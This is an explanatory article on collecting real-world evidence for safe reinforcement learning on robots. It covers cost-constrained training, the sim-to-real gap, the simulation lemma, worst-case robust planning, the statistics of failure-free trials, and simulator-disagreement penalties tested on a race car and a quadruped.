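# Collecting real-world data for safe reinforcement learning on physical machines

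## What reinforcement learning on a physical machine involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves a machine's behaviour by trial and error. The machine tries an action and gets a score for the result, and the algorithm adjusts the behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Unlike errors in a board game, which only waste computing time, errors by a robot or vehicle can strip a gear or injure a bystander.

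A wheeled robot might, for example, have to cross a furnished room quickly without hitting anything. It reads its sensors and sets a speed and a steering angle ten times a second. The rule that turns readings into settings is the *policy*. It is usually a neural network, and training means changing the numbers inside it. Engineers score each step with a *reward*, such as the distance gained towards the far door. They count unsafe events separately as a *cost*, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The *cost limit* is the highest average cost per crossing that they will accept.

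Engineers keep the collision count separate from the reward. If they subtracted collisions from the reward instead, a machine could make up for hitting a cabinet by crossing the room fast enough. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the separation keeps training from reaching high rewards through harmful behaviour, a failure known as reward hacking.

### The standard formal problem

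Researchers usually write the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. In the notation of Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^{t}\, c_t\Big]\le \ell .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $t$ counts the decision steps from zero, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\ell$ is the cost limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over many runs of that policy on the real machine. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$, both at least 0 and below 1, make later rewards and costs count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, apart from chance, what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A motor that has been heating up for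 an hour breaks this assumption unless the state includes its temperature.

Under this definition, a policy is safe if its average cost stays at or below $\ell$, which is a weaker requirement than the word "safe" suggests. With $\ell = 0.01$, and ignoring the discount, a robot that hits something on one crossing in a hundred is safe. Hitting a toddler counts the same as hitting a wastepaper basket unless someone gave the two events different costs. The discount weakens the requirement further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds into the run counts for only 0.37 of a collision at the start. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety requirements by strength. Hard constraints, which hold at every step, are the strongest, followed by probabilistic constraints, which hold with at least a stated probability. The lowest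 level, where the method only encourages compliance, includes limits on average cost.

### Training in a simulator

Most of the trial and error happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the robot and the room would respond to each action. A real robot, as Tangri and Calliess put it, has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them, but a simulated robot can crash without doing any damage. Simulated experience is also far cheaper and faster to collect. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

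The drawback is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the real machine respond to the same actions. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the reality gap and distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and on the real machine. The performance gap can be a misleading measure of safety because engineers usually compute it from reward. The wheeled robot might cross the real room as fast as the simulated one and still clip a table leg on every third run.

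The usual remedy is *domain randomization*. Engineers train the policy in many simulators, drawing friction, mass, sensor noise and delay at random from chosen ranges, and hope that a policy that works in all of them will also work outside simulation. This narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but Tangri and Calliess point out that it does not certify a particular policy on a particular machine.

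The trouble with leaving the simulator has had a standard inventory for some years. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, listed nine difficulties, and the journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2021), kept the same nine:

- learning on the live system from few samples
- unknown and possibly long delays
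- large numbers of sensor readings and possible actions
- constraints that the system should never or rarely violate
- conditions that the sensors do not show or that change over time
- rewards with several aims, or badly specified ones
- the need to choose actions quickly
- learning from fixed logs of another controller
- policies that operators can understand

For every item except the last, they built simulated tasks that reproduce the difficulty and trained two leading algorithms of the time on them. Performance fell as they delayed observations or actions by up to 20 steps, but delaying rewards had less effect. Each training run took 30,000 attempts, which would take a real robot three weeks without a pause at one attempt a minute. Because the tests ran in a simulator, the results only show how the algorithms respond to modelled difficulties, which are milder than those left out of the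 model because nobody thought of them.

### What makes an environment hard to predict

An environment is hard to predict when nobody can model its effects on the machine accurately enough in advance. Contact causes much of this difficulty, because real surfaces deform, stick and slip, while simulators replace them with points and springs to save computing time. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged research robot whose early policies earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet very fast. The simulator's contact model turned the jitter into forward motion. The same jitter did not move the physical robot forward, and the team had to change the softness and damping of the simulated contacts.

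The same team also had a problem with friction. They measured the floor's friction coefficient by standing the robot on a tilted plate of the same material, and entered the result, 0.6, in the simulator. But as the robot walked, its feet ground fine dust out of the wooden board. The dust built up and changed the friction, so the measured value was no longer accurate.

Most simulators also assume rigid bodies, which makes soft objects hard to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues mention researchers who modeled a soft pneumatic arm with a finite-element model, which divides the material into small pieces and computes the forces between them. The researchers still trained a neural network to add corrective forces. Moving air is harder to simulate in one respect. Turbulence is chaotic, so two gusts that begin almost alike soon differ, and even a perfect model would not reproduce a given flight.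 Researchers have also trained a network for fast quadrotors to supply the forces that the aerodynamic model leaves out.

Many simulators leave out delay, though it is easier to measure than turbulence. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by watching a screen and moving a joystick. They measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds from image to joystick movement, not counting the time a neural network would take to choose the action. A wheeled robot with the same delay, moving at 2 metres a second, would travel 33 centimetres before its brakes came on.

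A motor can take many minutes to overheat, but a training attempt lasts only a few seconds. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, carry a 5 kg load while walking at 1 metre a second under a learned policy. It shut down after 19 minutes, because the Go2 stops when any one motor reaches about 86 °C. Over 20 seconds, 10 extra watts of heating raise a motor's temperature by about half a degree, though the same 10 watts would eventually raise it by about twenty. The training data therefore contain almost no sign of the overheating that stops the robot.

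Wear happens even more slowly, and unevenly. The Open Ant's feet developed holes during learning, and plastic gears in the first version of the joystick robot wore out. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), a stress test for networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, models wear as increased friction, play between gear teeth and give in the joints. The amounts differ from joint to joint, which a single "age" setting in a simulator would not capture.

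People are the hardest part of the environment to model. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually represent them as figures with preset paths and a few simple reactions, and training can produce a policy that depends on those reactions. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot may learn to drive straight at them because that is the quickest way across the room.

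### Missing data and changing conditions

More data would cure some of this. If engineers do not know how slippery the floor is, fifty braking runs will tell them. Wendl and colleagues make the idea precise by writing the machine's behaviour as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t ,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $f$ an unknown but fixed function and $\omega_t$ random noise. Their algorithm keeps the set of all models that are consistent with the data so far, and each new episode can only make that set smaller. Noise does not go away in the same manner. Two stops from the same speed will still differ by a few centimetres, and further runs only measure the spread more exactly.

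That description assumes that $f$ is fixed. If a cleaner waxes the floor, $f$ changes, and the old braking runs may already have ruled out the model that is now correct. Collecting more data beforehand would not have helped. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement learning systems should go on learning after deployment, illustrates the effect with a simulated "rusting pendulum" whose friction grows over time. A policy trained while friction was low had never needed the larger torques that a rusty pivot requires, and its performance decayed once training stopped, while a policy that kept learning stayed near the optimum. When the pendulum's friction did not change, the policy that stopped learning did as well as the one that continued.

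Continued learning on a real machine carries its own risk because it requires continued trial and error. Engineers also can't always tell which situation they are in. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that hidden wear or a failing sensor can look like noise, gradual change, or a random difference between robots.

### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

Some algorithms repeatedly break the safety limits during training before producing a policy that respects them, which is acceptable in a simulator but can cause serious damage with a physical robot. *Safe exploration* means trying new actions while staying within the limits throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues require the policy used in every episode to meet the cost limit, even if the robot's crossings are still slow. Training often starts with a *baseline policy*, perhaps a slow one, that engineers already accept as safe and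 that drives the robot while it collects data. Some designs add a safety filter, which replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe.

Learning safely does not show that the finished policy is safe. If a robot learned at walking pace with a technician beside the stop button, its training provides little evidence that it will be safe moving at full speed with nobody watching.

The harm can fall on the hardware, the surroundings or people, and one limit rarely covers all three. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore include several constraints in the formal problem, each with its own limit, and mention temperature, contact force, battery level and moving obstacles as examples. Hardware damage is sometimes quick to repair. When a leg of the Open Ant broke during a learning run, Lupu and colleagues fixed it within ten minutes and carried on. An injury to a person can't be treated as a brief interruption.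 The limits can also conflict. Cutting the torque protects a hot motor, but it can make a legged robot lose its balance and fall on whatever is next to it.

### How much a run of safe trials proves

Suppose each crossing ends in a collision with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean crossings in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

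$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 13.9% |
| 50 | up to 5.8% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

A robot that crashes on 26% of crossings would still complete ten in a row without a crash about once in every twenty tests, so ten perfect crossings do not rule out a crash rate of one in four. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 clean crossings, which take 50 hours at one a minute. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies from counted failures, uses an exact form of the bound that also covers tests with failures. Under that bound, one collision raises the number of crossings needed to about 4,700.

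Comparing policies also takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

All these figures assume independent trials under unchanged conditions. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or one continuous run. Fifty crossings in one afternoon share the same floor, battery and furniture, so they provide less evidence than fifty crossings on fifty different days. Conditions are also hard to keep unchanged in a long test, because 3,000 crossings wear down the tyres.

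### Kinds of evidence

Few teams can run 3,000 crossings for every new policy, so researchers also argue for safety in other ways. A mathematical proof covers every run, but only for machines that satisfy its assumptions. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee, for example, requires a known bound on how abruptly the machine's response can change. Paired trials test the assumptions directly by running the same policy in simulation and on hardware, but only on the machines the laboratory owns. *SPiDR* (2025), which presents a method for training safe policies entirely in simulation, reports such tests on two real robots. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under an older policy to estimate how a new one would behave. Tangri and Calliess use it to decide whether to use a candidate policy before it runs on the machine.

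Learning sessions on real robots usually last minutes or hours, and they show what breaks and how often a person has to step in. Studies of hardware protection measure currents, temperatures and forces, which are more relevant to damage to the machine than to danger to people nearby. Human operators and fleets of robots produce far more data, and records from industrial plants and outdoor machines cover long enough periods to show the effects of wear and weather. But even a large dataset may contain little information about danger. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in the logs of working systems, and add that operators often take the safety limits for granted and never write them down.

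## Why a safety proof in simulation may not hold on the machine

Suppose the wheeled robot crosses the room at 2 metres a second, and its engineers want to prove that it will never hit the cabinet. If it brakes as hard as the floor allows, it travels

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

before it stops. Here $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and floor, and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The simulated floor has a coefficient of 0.6, which gives 0.34 metres. The engineers make the robot brake as soon as anything comes within 0.5 metres, and they can prove that it always stops in time. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.3 it needs 0.68 metres and hits the cabinet. The proof contains no mistake. It holds for every floor with a coefficient of at least 0.41, and the second floor is more slippery than that.

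A better friction measurement would have prevented this collision, but it would not help with effects that the formula leaves out, such as a delay before the brakes act. A delay of 165 milliseconds, like the video-game robot's, would raise the stopping distance to 0.67 metres even on the good floor.

### Proofs that assume a bound

Proofs for more complicated machines depend on their models in the same way. Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that engineers define so that it is zero or positive in every safe state. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard condition. The filter uses a model of the machine to compute how fast $h$ would change under each possible action, and it permits only actions for which

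$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. While $h$ is large it may fall, but at zero it may fall no further, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For the braking robot, $h$ could be the distance to the cabinet minus the stopping distance. Full braking on the simulated floor keeps $h$ constant, because both distances shrink at the same rate. On a floor with half the friction, the stopping distance shrinks only half as fast as the distance to the cabinet, so $h$ drops below zero even though the filter is already braking as hard as it can.

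Guerrier and colleagues point out that the basic versions need a model of both the robot and its surroundings, and errors in the model affect the guarantee. Robust versions allow for error. For example, the engineers might assume that no disturbance ever reduces the robot's deceleration by more than $W$. Covering the drop in friction from 0.6 to 0.3 requires a $W$ of 2.9 m/s².

The theorem requires a number $W$ that no disturbance exceeds, but the engineers have only an estimate from one floor. To get it, they could make fifty test stops and take the largest shortfall they see. By the arithmetic behind the table of safe trials in the previous section, up to 5.8% of later stops could still exceed that shortfall, at 95% confidence, even if the floor never changes. The engineers can add a safety factor, but its size is a matter of judgement. Fifty stops on the laboratory's floor also don't show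 how large the shortfall could be on the customer's.

### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

When the safety requirement is a limit on average cost, a standard result called the simulation lemma connects the simulator's error to the cost on the machine. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh, and Tangri and Calliess state a version for costs.

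The lemma measures mismatch by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. If the simulator gives the robot no chance of sliding into the table leg on the next step and the true chance is 0.001, the mismatch is at least 0.001. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the mismatch between simulated and real starting states. Let $\varepsilon_T(\pi)$ be the one-step mismatch, averaged over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits in the simulator, with early visits counting more. Then

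$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma_c}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma_c\,\varepsilon_T(\pi)}{1-\gamma_c}\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs.

The proof compares the simulator and the real machine one step at a time. The total discounted cost of a run is at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma_c)$, which is the total when every step has the maximum cost. If the policy runs in the simulator but the next state at one step comes from the real machine, the expected future cost changes by at most the mismatch at that step times this maximum total. The proof repeats the replacement at every step, and the discount weights for all steps after the first sum to $\gamma_c/(1-\gamma_c)$. Multiplying the mismatch, the maximum total, and this sum gives the second term of the bound. The first term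 covers the mismatch in starting states.

Take a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, identical starting states and an average one-step mismatch of 0.001. Total cost then lies between 0 and 100, and the permitted excess is

$$100\times\frac{0.99\times 0.001}{0.01} = 9.9 .$$

If the simulator is wrong about one step in a thousand, a policy with a simulated cost of 2 could therefore have a cost as high as 11.9 on the machine. To guarantee a cost of at most 10 there, the engineers would need a simulated cost of 0.1 or less.

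This figure is a worst case, which assumes that a single wrong step leads to the maximum cost for the rest of the run, as if the robot slid into a corner and stayed pressed against the cabinet. If it bumps the cabinet once and drives on, the same mismatch adds only about 0.1. The hundredfold difference depends on whether the machine can recover from an error, which the bound does not take into account. A legged robot that falls and cannot get up is close to the worst case, while a heavy cart that coasts to a halt is far from it.

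Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual derivation overcounts the probability that the simulator misplaces. It adds another 0.1% at every step, so the total exceeds 100% after a thousand steps. They instead tracked the overlap between the state probabilities in simulation and on the machine. With a mismatch of at most 0.001 in every state, at least 0.999 of the overlap survives each step, so at least 90% remains after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. In the example, this lowers the permitted excess from 9.9 to 9.0. They also constructed a pair of two-state models that reaches their bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

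Their version requires a limit on the mismatch in every state. If only the average mismatch is limited, the full 9.9 is possible, because all the error can occur at the start. For example, a 10% chance of sliding into the corner on the first step averages to 0.001 over the discounted run.

The horizon matters more than this refinement. The table keeps the mismatch at 0.001 and changes only the discount factor.

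| Discount factor | Time horizon at ten decisions a second | Highest possible cost | Excess allowed by the standard bound | Excess allowed by Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 17 minutes | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the standard bound by about a hundred, because the robot has ten times as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake can add cost for ten times as long. At a horizon of 17 minutes, the standard bound is ten times the highest possible cost, and even the exact version is 91% of that maximum.

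*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two sources of this error. A "response error" occurs when the simulator is wrong about what happens in the machine's actual state. A "state-displacement error" occurs when earlier mistakes have put the machine in a different state from the simulated one. The response error at any one step stays within a fixed limit, but the displacement can grow from step to step.

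Total variation can also overstate small errors in a robot's predicted position. If a noise-free simulator puts the robot's next position one millimetre from the true one, the two predictions have no outcome in common, and the mismatch takes its maximum value of 1. *SPiDR* therefore measures the mismatch by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. It multiplies this distance by a constant $L_C$, the most that future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit, so the result scales with the size of the error. The bound is weakest near an accident because of $L_C$. In the middle of an open floor $L_C$ is small, but at the top of a staircase, where a one-millimetre shift can make the robot fall, it becomes very large or does not exist.

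### Why an average over simulators gives no guarantee

Domain randomization accounts for uncertainty about the floor by training the robot in many simulators instead of one, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe on some floors. Suppose engineers train the robot on five simulated floors and its costs are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 22. The average is 6, so the policy meets a limit of 10. If the customer's floor resembles the fifth, the real cost is 22, more than twice the limit. The policy passed even though the training set included the dangerous floor, because the limit applied only to the average.

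Using more simulators doesn't change this. If the cost is 2 on ordinary floors and the limit on the average is 10, up to 8% of floors could have the maximum cost of 100 without exceeding the limit. Out of four thousand simulated floors, the robot could collide constantly on more than three hundred.

The average would be the right figure for a robot that crossed a new floor each time, drawn from the same distribution. Some delivery robots may come close to that. But most machines work in one place for a long time, and safety on the other four floors does not reduce the risk for the owner of the fifth.

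Engineers who check the costs floor by floor would notice the 22, but not an error that all their simulators share. *SPiDR* gives a constructed example. From its starting state, a machine moves either to a state with reward 1 and cost 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. Action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 on the real machine. For action B, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 50.49 on the expected discounted cost, both actions comply in simulation, and training chooses A because it earns more reward. On the real machine, A's cost is 51.48, which exceeds the limit, and only B complies.

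The violation in this example is only 2% of the limit, and it shrinks as the simulators improve. But no choice of weights for the average would have prevented it, because every simulator was wrong in the same direction.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

The obvious repair is to replace the average with the maximum. Engineers choose a set $\mathcal U$ of models that they consider possible, the *uncertainty set*, and require the policy to respect the cost limit under all of them. The result is a *robust constrained Markov decision process*. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, state it with costs throughout. Written with a reward, it is

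$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U} J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U} C_P(\pi)\le \ell ,$$

where $J_P$ and $C_P$ are the policy's expected reward and cost under model $P$, and $\ell$ is the cost limit. Under this rule the policy with a worst cost of 22 fails, and training has to find one that drives more carefully on the fifth floor.

The set can come from data. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes how to estimate each transition probability from past records and put a confidence interval around it, so the set is narrower where the engineers have more observations. *Fuz-RL* (2026) instead starts from one nominal model and includes every model within a distance that someone has to choose.

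The robot must travel more slowly if its safety guarantee has to cover slipperier floors. To stop within 0.5 metres on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it can travel at up to 2.43 metres a second. If the guarantee must also cover floors with coefficients down to 0.3, the limit falls to 1.72, and if it must cover floors down to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.99. The robot must then keep to the lower limit even on dry floors. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and mentions approaches that consider only a chosen fraction of the possible models. Those approaches let the robot travel faster, but the guarantee no longer covers the models they leave out.

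A robot can guarantee a higher return if it can find out which model applies. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a decision that arises every second step and two possible models. In one model the first action always leads to the good state, and in the other the second action does. The best rule without memory tosses a coin each time and is right half the time. A rule with memory can toss a coin once, see where the chosen action leads, and take the correct action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the guaranteed return from 24.9 to 49.3. A wheeled robot could do something similar by braking gently at low speed before it crosses the room. The method depends on the model staying the same after the test, so it would fail if there were a wet patch halfway across.

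Worst-case returns can also be hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Researchers therefore usually assume *rectangular* sets, in which the worst outcome can be chosen separately for each state and action. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that the search for the worst model then splits into many small searches. This assumption adds pessimism, since a rectangular set can include a floor that is slippery exactly where the robot brakes and has good grip everywhere else.

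Adding a cost limit makes the problem harder again, even for rectangular sets. Kitamura and colleagues observe that the worst model for reward can differ from the worst model for cost. A thick carpet might slow the robot down most, while a waxed floor causes the most collisions. The usual algorithms combine reward and cost into one number and improve the policy in small steps. With two different worst models, the improvement for one can cancel the improvement for the other, and the algorithm stops at a poor policy. Later work by Kitamura and colleagues shows that finding a nearly optimal policy for these problems is NP-hard even with rectangular sets. They had earlier proposed a method to avoid stopping at a poor policy, with a proof that it finds a nearly optimal one, but have since withdrawn the main result in an erratum.

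Engineers can still find a safe policy if one exists, at least for machines with a modest number of distinct states, but they may be unable to find the best one. Checking one policy's worst-case cost over a rectangular set and finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost both remain feasible, because they are robust problems without a separate limit.

For robots with continuous states and neural-network policies, even the check becomes approximate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes a common substitute. A second learning algorithm adjusts the simulator's parameters to make the policy fail, and the two take turns improving. This can make the policy considerably more robust, but it proves nothing about the worst case, because the second algorithm may never find it.

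The guarantee also covers only models in the set. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* states it for any "admissible" model, and a model of a floor with an oil spill may not be admissible. A robot that drives at 1.72 metres a second and plans for friction coefficients of at least 0.3 allows 0.5 metres to stop. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 0.75 metres, so it overshoots by 0.25 metres, an error whose size the theory does not predict.

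A set that varies the wrong quantity can fail even on an ordinary floor. Suppose the same cautious robot has the 165-millisecond delay and drives on a floor with a coefficient of 0.6, twice the friction it planned for. It rolls 28 centimetres before braking and needs another 25 to stop, which is 3 centimetres more than it has, so it hits the cabinet. The allowance for slippery floors happened to offset most of the delay, but the engineers had no reason to expect it to offset enough.

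### How training finds the simulator's errors

The discussion so far has treated the policy and the simulator's errors as independent. Training connects them because it searches for policies that score well in the simulator, and a simulator error that favors a policy can raise its score as much as real skill. Guerrier and colleagues call the result model bias, where a policy controls the model well but performs poorly on the real system. The Open Ant's foot-jittering policies are an example.

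Selection can produce this effect even when the training algorithm has no fault. Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true cost of 12, above the limit of 10, and the simulator's estimates of their costs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest simulated cost among the 100 will be about 7 on average. With 10,000 candidates, it will be about 4.3. An engineer who picks the best candidate sees a policy well within the limit, but its true cost is still 12. In practice, similar policies have similar errors, so 10,000 candidates are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. On the other hand, training changes the policy step by step in whatever direction improves the simulated result, rather than drawing candidates at random.

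Choosing a policy by its performance in the simulator can also double the loss of performance. Lobel and Parr compare the policy that is best in the simulator with the one that is best in reality. The simulator may overestimate the first by the full bound and underestimate the second by the same amount, so the first can perform worse in reality by up to twice the bound. With the earlier numbers, that is 18 points of reward on a scale of 0 to 100. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* arrives at the same factor of two.

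Training also makes earlier measurements of the simulator's accuracy less reliable, because the mismatch $\varepsilon_T(\pi)$ is an average over the states that one policy visits. Engineers might compare simulator and robot while a slow baseline policy drives, and find an average mismatch of 0.001. A policy trained afterwards may take corners fast enough for the tyres to slip, where the simulator is much less accurate, so the figure of 0.001 does not apply to it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the simulation lemma, whose error bound has one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected them.

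A mismatch limit that holds in every state, like the one Lobel and Parr assume, does not have this weakness, because it still applies wherever training leads the policy. It is much harder to establish, since it has to cover states the real machine has never visited, including those that engineers keep it away from because they are dangerous. Another remedy is to make training avoid the places where the simulator is doubtful. *SPiDR* does this by adding a penalty to the cost wherever its randomized simulators disagree.

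### When a valid bound is available

People who rely on simulation can fairly reply that a guarantee requires only a valid bound on the simulator's error, not a perfect simulator. If the friction coefficient is at least 0.3 and the brakes act immediately, 1.72 metres a second is safe, even if the simulator uses the wrong friction for every floor in the building.

Engineers can bound some quantities through what they build or inspect, without relying on the simulator's predictions. For example, a motor's gearing and supply voltage limit how fast a robot can drive on level ground. If the limit is 0.99 metres a second, the robot stops within half a metre on any level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1 or more, whatever its neural network does, provided the brakes work without delay. Engineers can also control the surroundings, for instance by laying a single type of floor in a warehouse,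 cleaning it on a schedule and measuring its friction every morning.

People are a harder case, because a valid bound on their movement is too wide to be useful. Nobody can predict where a visitor will walk next, but an engineer might assume that visitors walk no faster than 2 metres a second. The robot takes 0.58 seconds to stop from 1.72 metres a second on the slippery floor, and in that time a person walking towards it covers 1.2 metres. Adding its own stopping distance, the robot would have to keep 1.7 metres away from everyone, so it would hardly move in a furnished room with several people.

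Confirming bounds on probabilities takes a great deal of data. Suppose the simulator gives a wheel a probability of one half of slipping on a certain join between two carpets at a certain speed. To confirm that figure to within 0.001 at 95% confidence, engineers need nearly a million tries. At ten tries a second, which is faster than any robot could manage, that would take 27 hours for one action in one state. If the simulator rules an event out, about 3,000 tries without an occurrence are enough for the same precision. But a robot has far too many combinations of state and action to test each of them 3,000 times, so engineers have to assume that nearby states behave alike. This assumption fails at edges and on contact.

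*SPiDR* bases its safety proof on the true distance between simulator and reality and the constant $L_C$, and it acknowledges that both are unknown in advance and can be estimated only with data from the real system. Because the method is meant to work without such data, it uses the disagreement among its own simulators instead. The theorem supporting this substitution assumes that the real machine's behaviour is close to the average of the simulators, that the simulators' predictions have some minimum spread, and that the possible states lie within a bounded region. The bounded region is a mild assumption for a robot in a room. The first assumption, however, is itself a bound on the sim-to-real gap, and simulations alone cannot test it. For example, if all the simulators leave out the braking delay, they can agree on where the robot stops and still be wrong.

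The off-policy evaluation that Tangri and Calliess use does not require a bound on the simulator's error. A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed but does not weaken the guarantee. Their proof still assumes that the machine and its surroundings do not change, so a freshly waxed floor would invalidate it, just as it does the braking calculation.

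## The same policy tested in simulation and on hardware

The engineers cannot learn from a simulation whether the customer's floor is more slippery than their proof allows. They can find out for one floor by running the same policy in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the costs. This requires a cost that they can measure in both places, which rules out many costs. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards and stopping rules may rely on information, such as exact collisions, that is not available on the real machine. For example, a simulator registers every time the wheeled robot grazes a sofa, but a real robot without touch sensors may log no grazes, making the policy look safer on hardware than in simulation.

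### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR* compares ordinary domain randomization with a version that has a modified cost. The modification rests on the idea that a simulator is least trustworthy where small changes in its parameters change its predictions most. At each step of a simulated run, the program passes the current state and action to $n$ further simulators with randomly drawn parameters and collects the next states they predict. It then adds up the variances of these predictions:

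$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the state that simulator $i$ predicts, such as a speed or a joint angle. Training then continues as usual, except that the cost of the step becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\, v(s,a),$$

and the average of this penalized cost has to stay within the original limit. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the disagreement counts.

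The wheeled robot could be simulated on three floors with friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A tenth of a second of full braking would slow it from 2 m/s to 1.61, 1.41 or 1.22 m/s, depending on the floor. The variance of these speeds is 0.039, so a weight of 26 makes the penalty for one step of full braking about as large as the penalty for a collision. All three floors have enough grip for gentle braking at 1 m/s², so the resulting speed is the same on each and the penalty is zero. Training therefore favours policies that brake early and gently, which works on all three floors.

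The disagreement tends to be large where one would expect trouble. In a simulated task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, it peaked when the pole was nearly upright and generally grew with the strength of the action. It also rose sharply when a four-legged robot stumbled or flipped over. The extra computation is modest. Eight simulators were enough to keep three simulated robots within their limits, and using up to 32 barely lengthened the training.

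### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

The team trained every policy only in simulation, then tested each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the impact speed quadrupled the cost.

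The Go1 had to follow random commands to walk and turn, and every policy received the same sequence. The cost was 1 on each control step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, because excessive joint movement can make the legs strike each other. The team chose this cost partly because the robot measures joint angles reliably.

With ordinary domain randomization, the policies met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. The penalized policies met it in both settings, and on the Go1 they also did so with a second learning algorithm. The added caution did little to reduce performance. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and hardware. On the car, the penalized policies performed the task better because the others often overshot the target.

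Ten trials are enough for such a comparison because the event that the Go1's cost measures, a joint entering its outer range, is frequent. It can happen on any control step, and each command lasted 1,000 steps, so even one trial yields many readings, although neighbouring readings are similar. Ten trials give weaker evidence about falls. None of the penalized policies fell, but ten trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 26%. A few clean runs on hardware cannot show that the simulator was good enough for that robot, but a large violation by a policy that passed in simulation shows that it was not.

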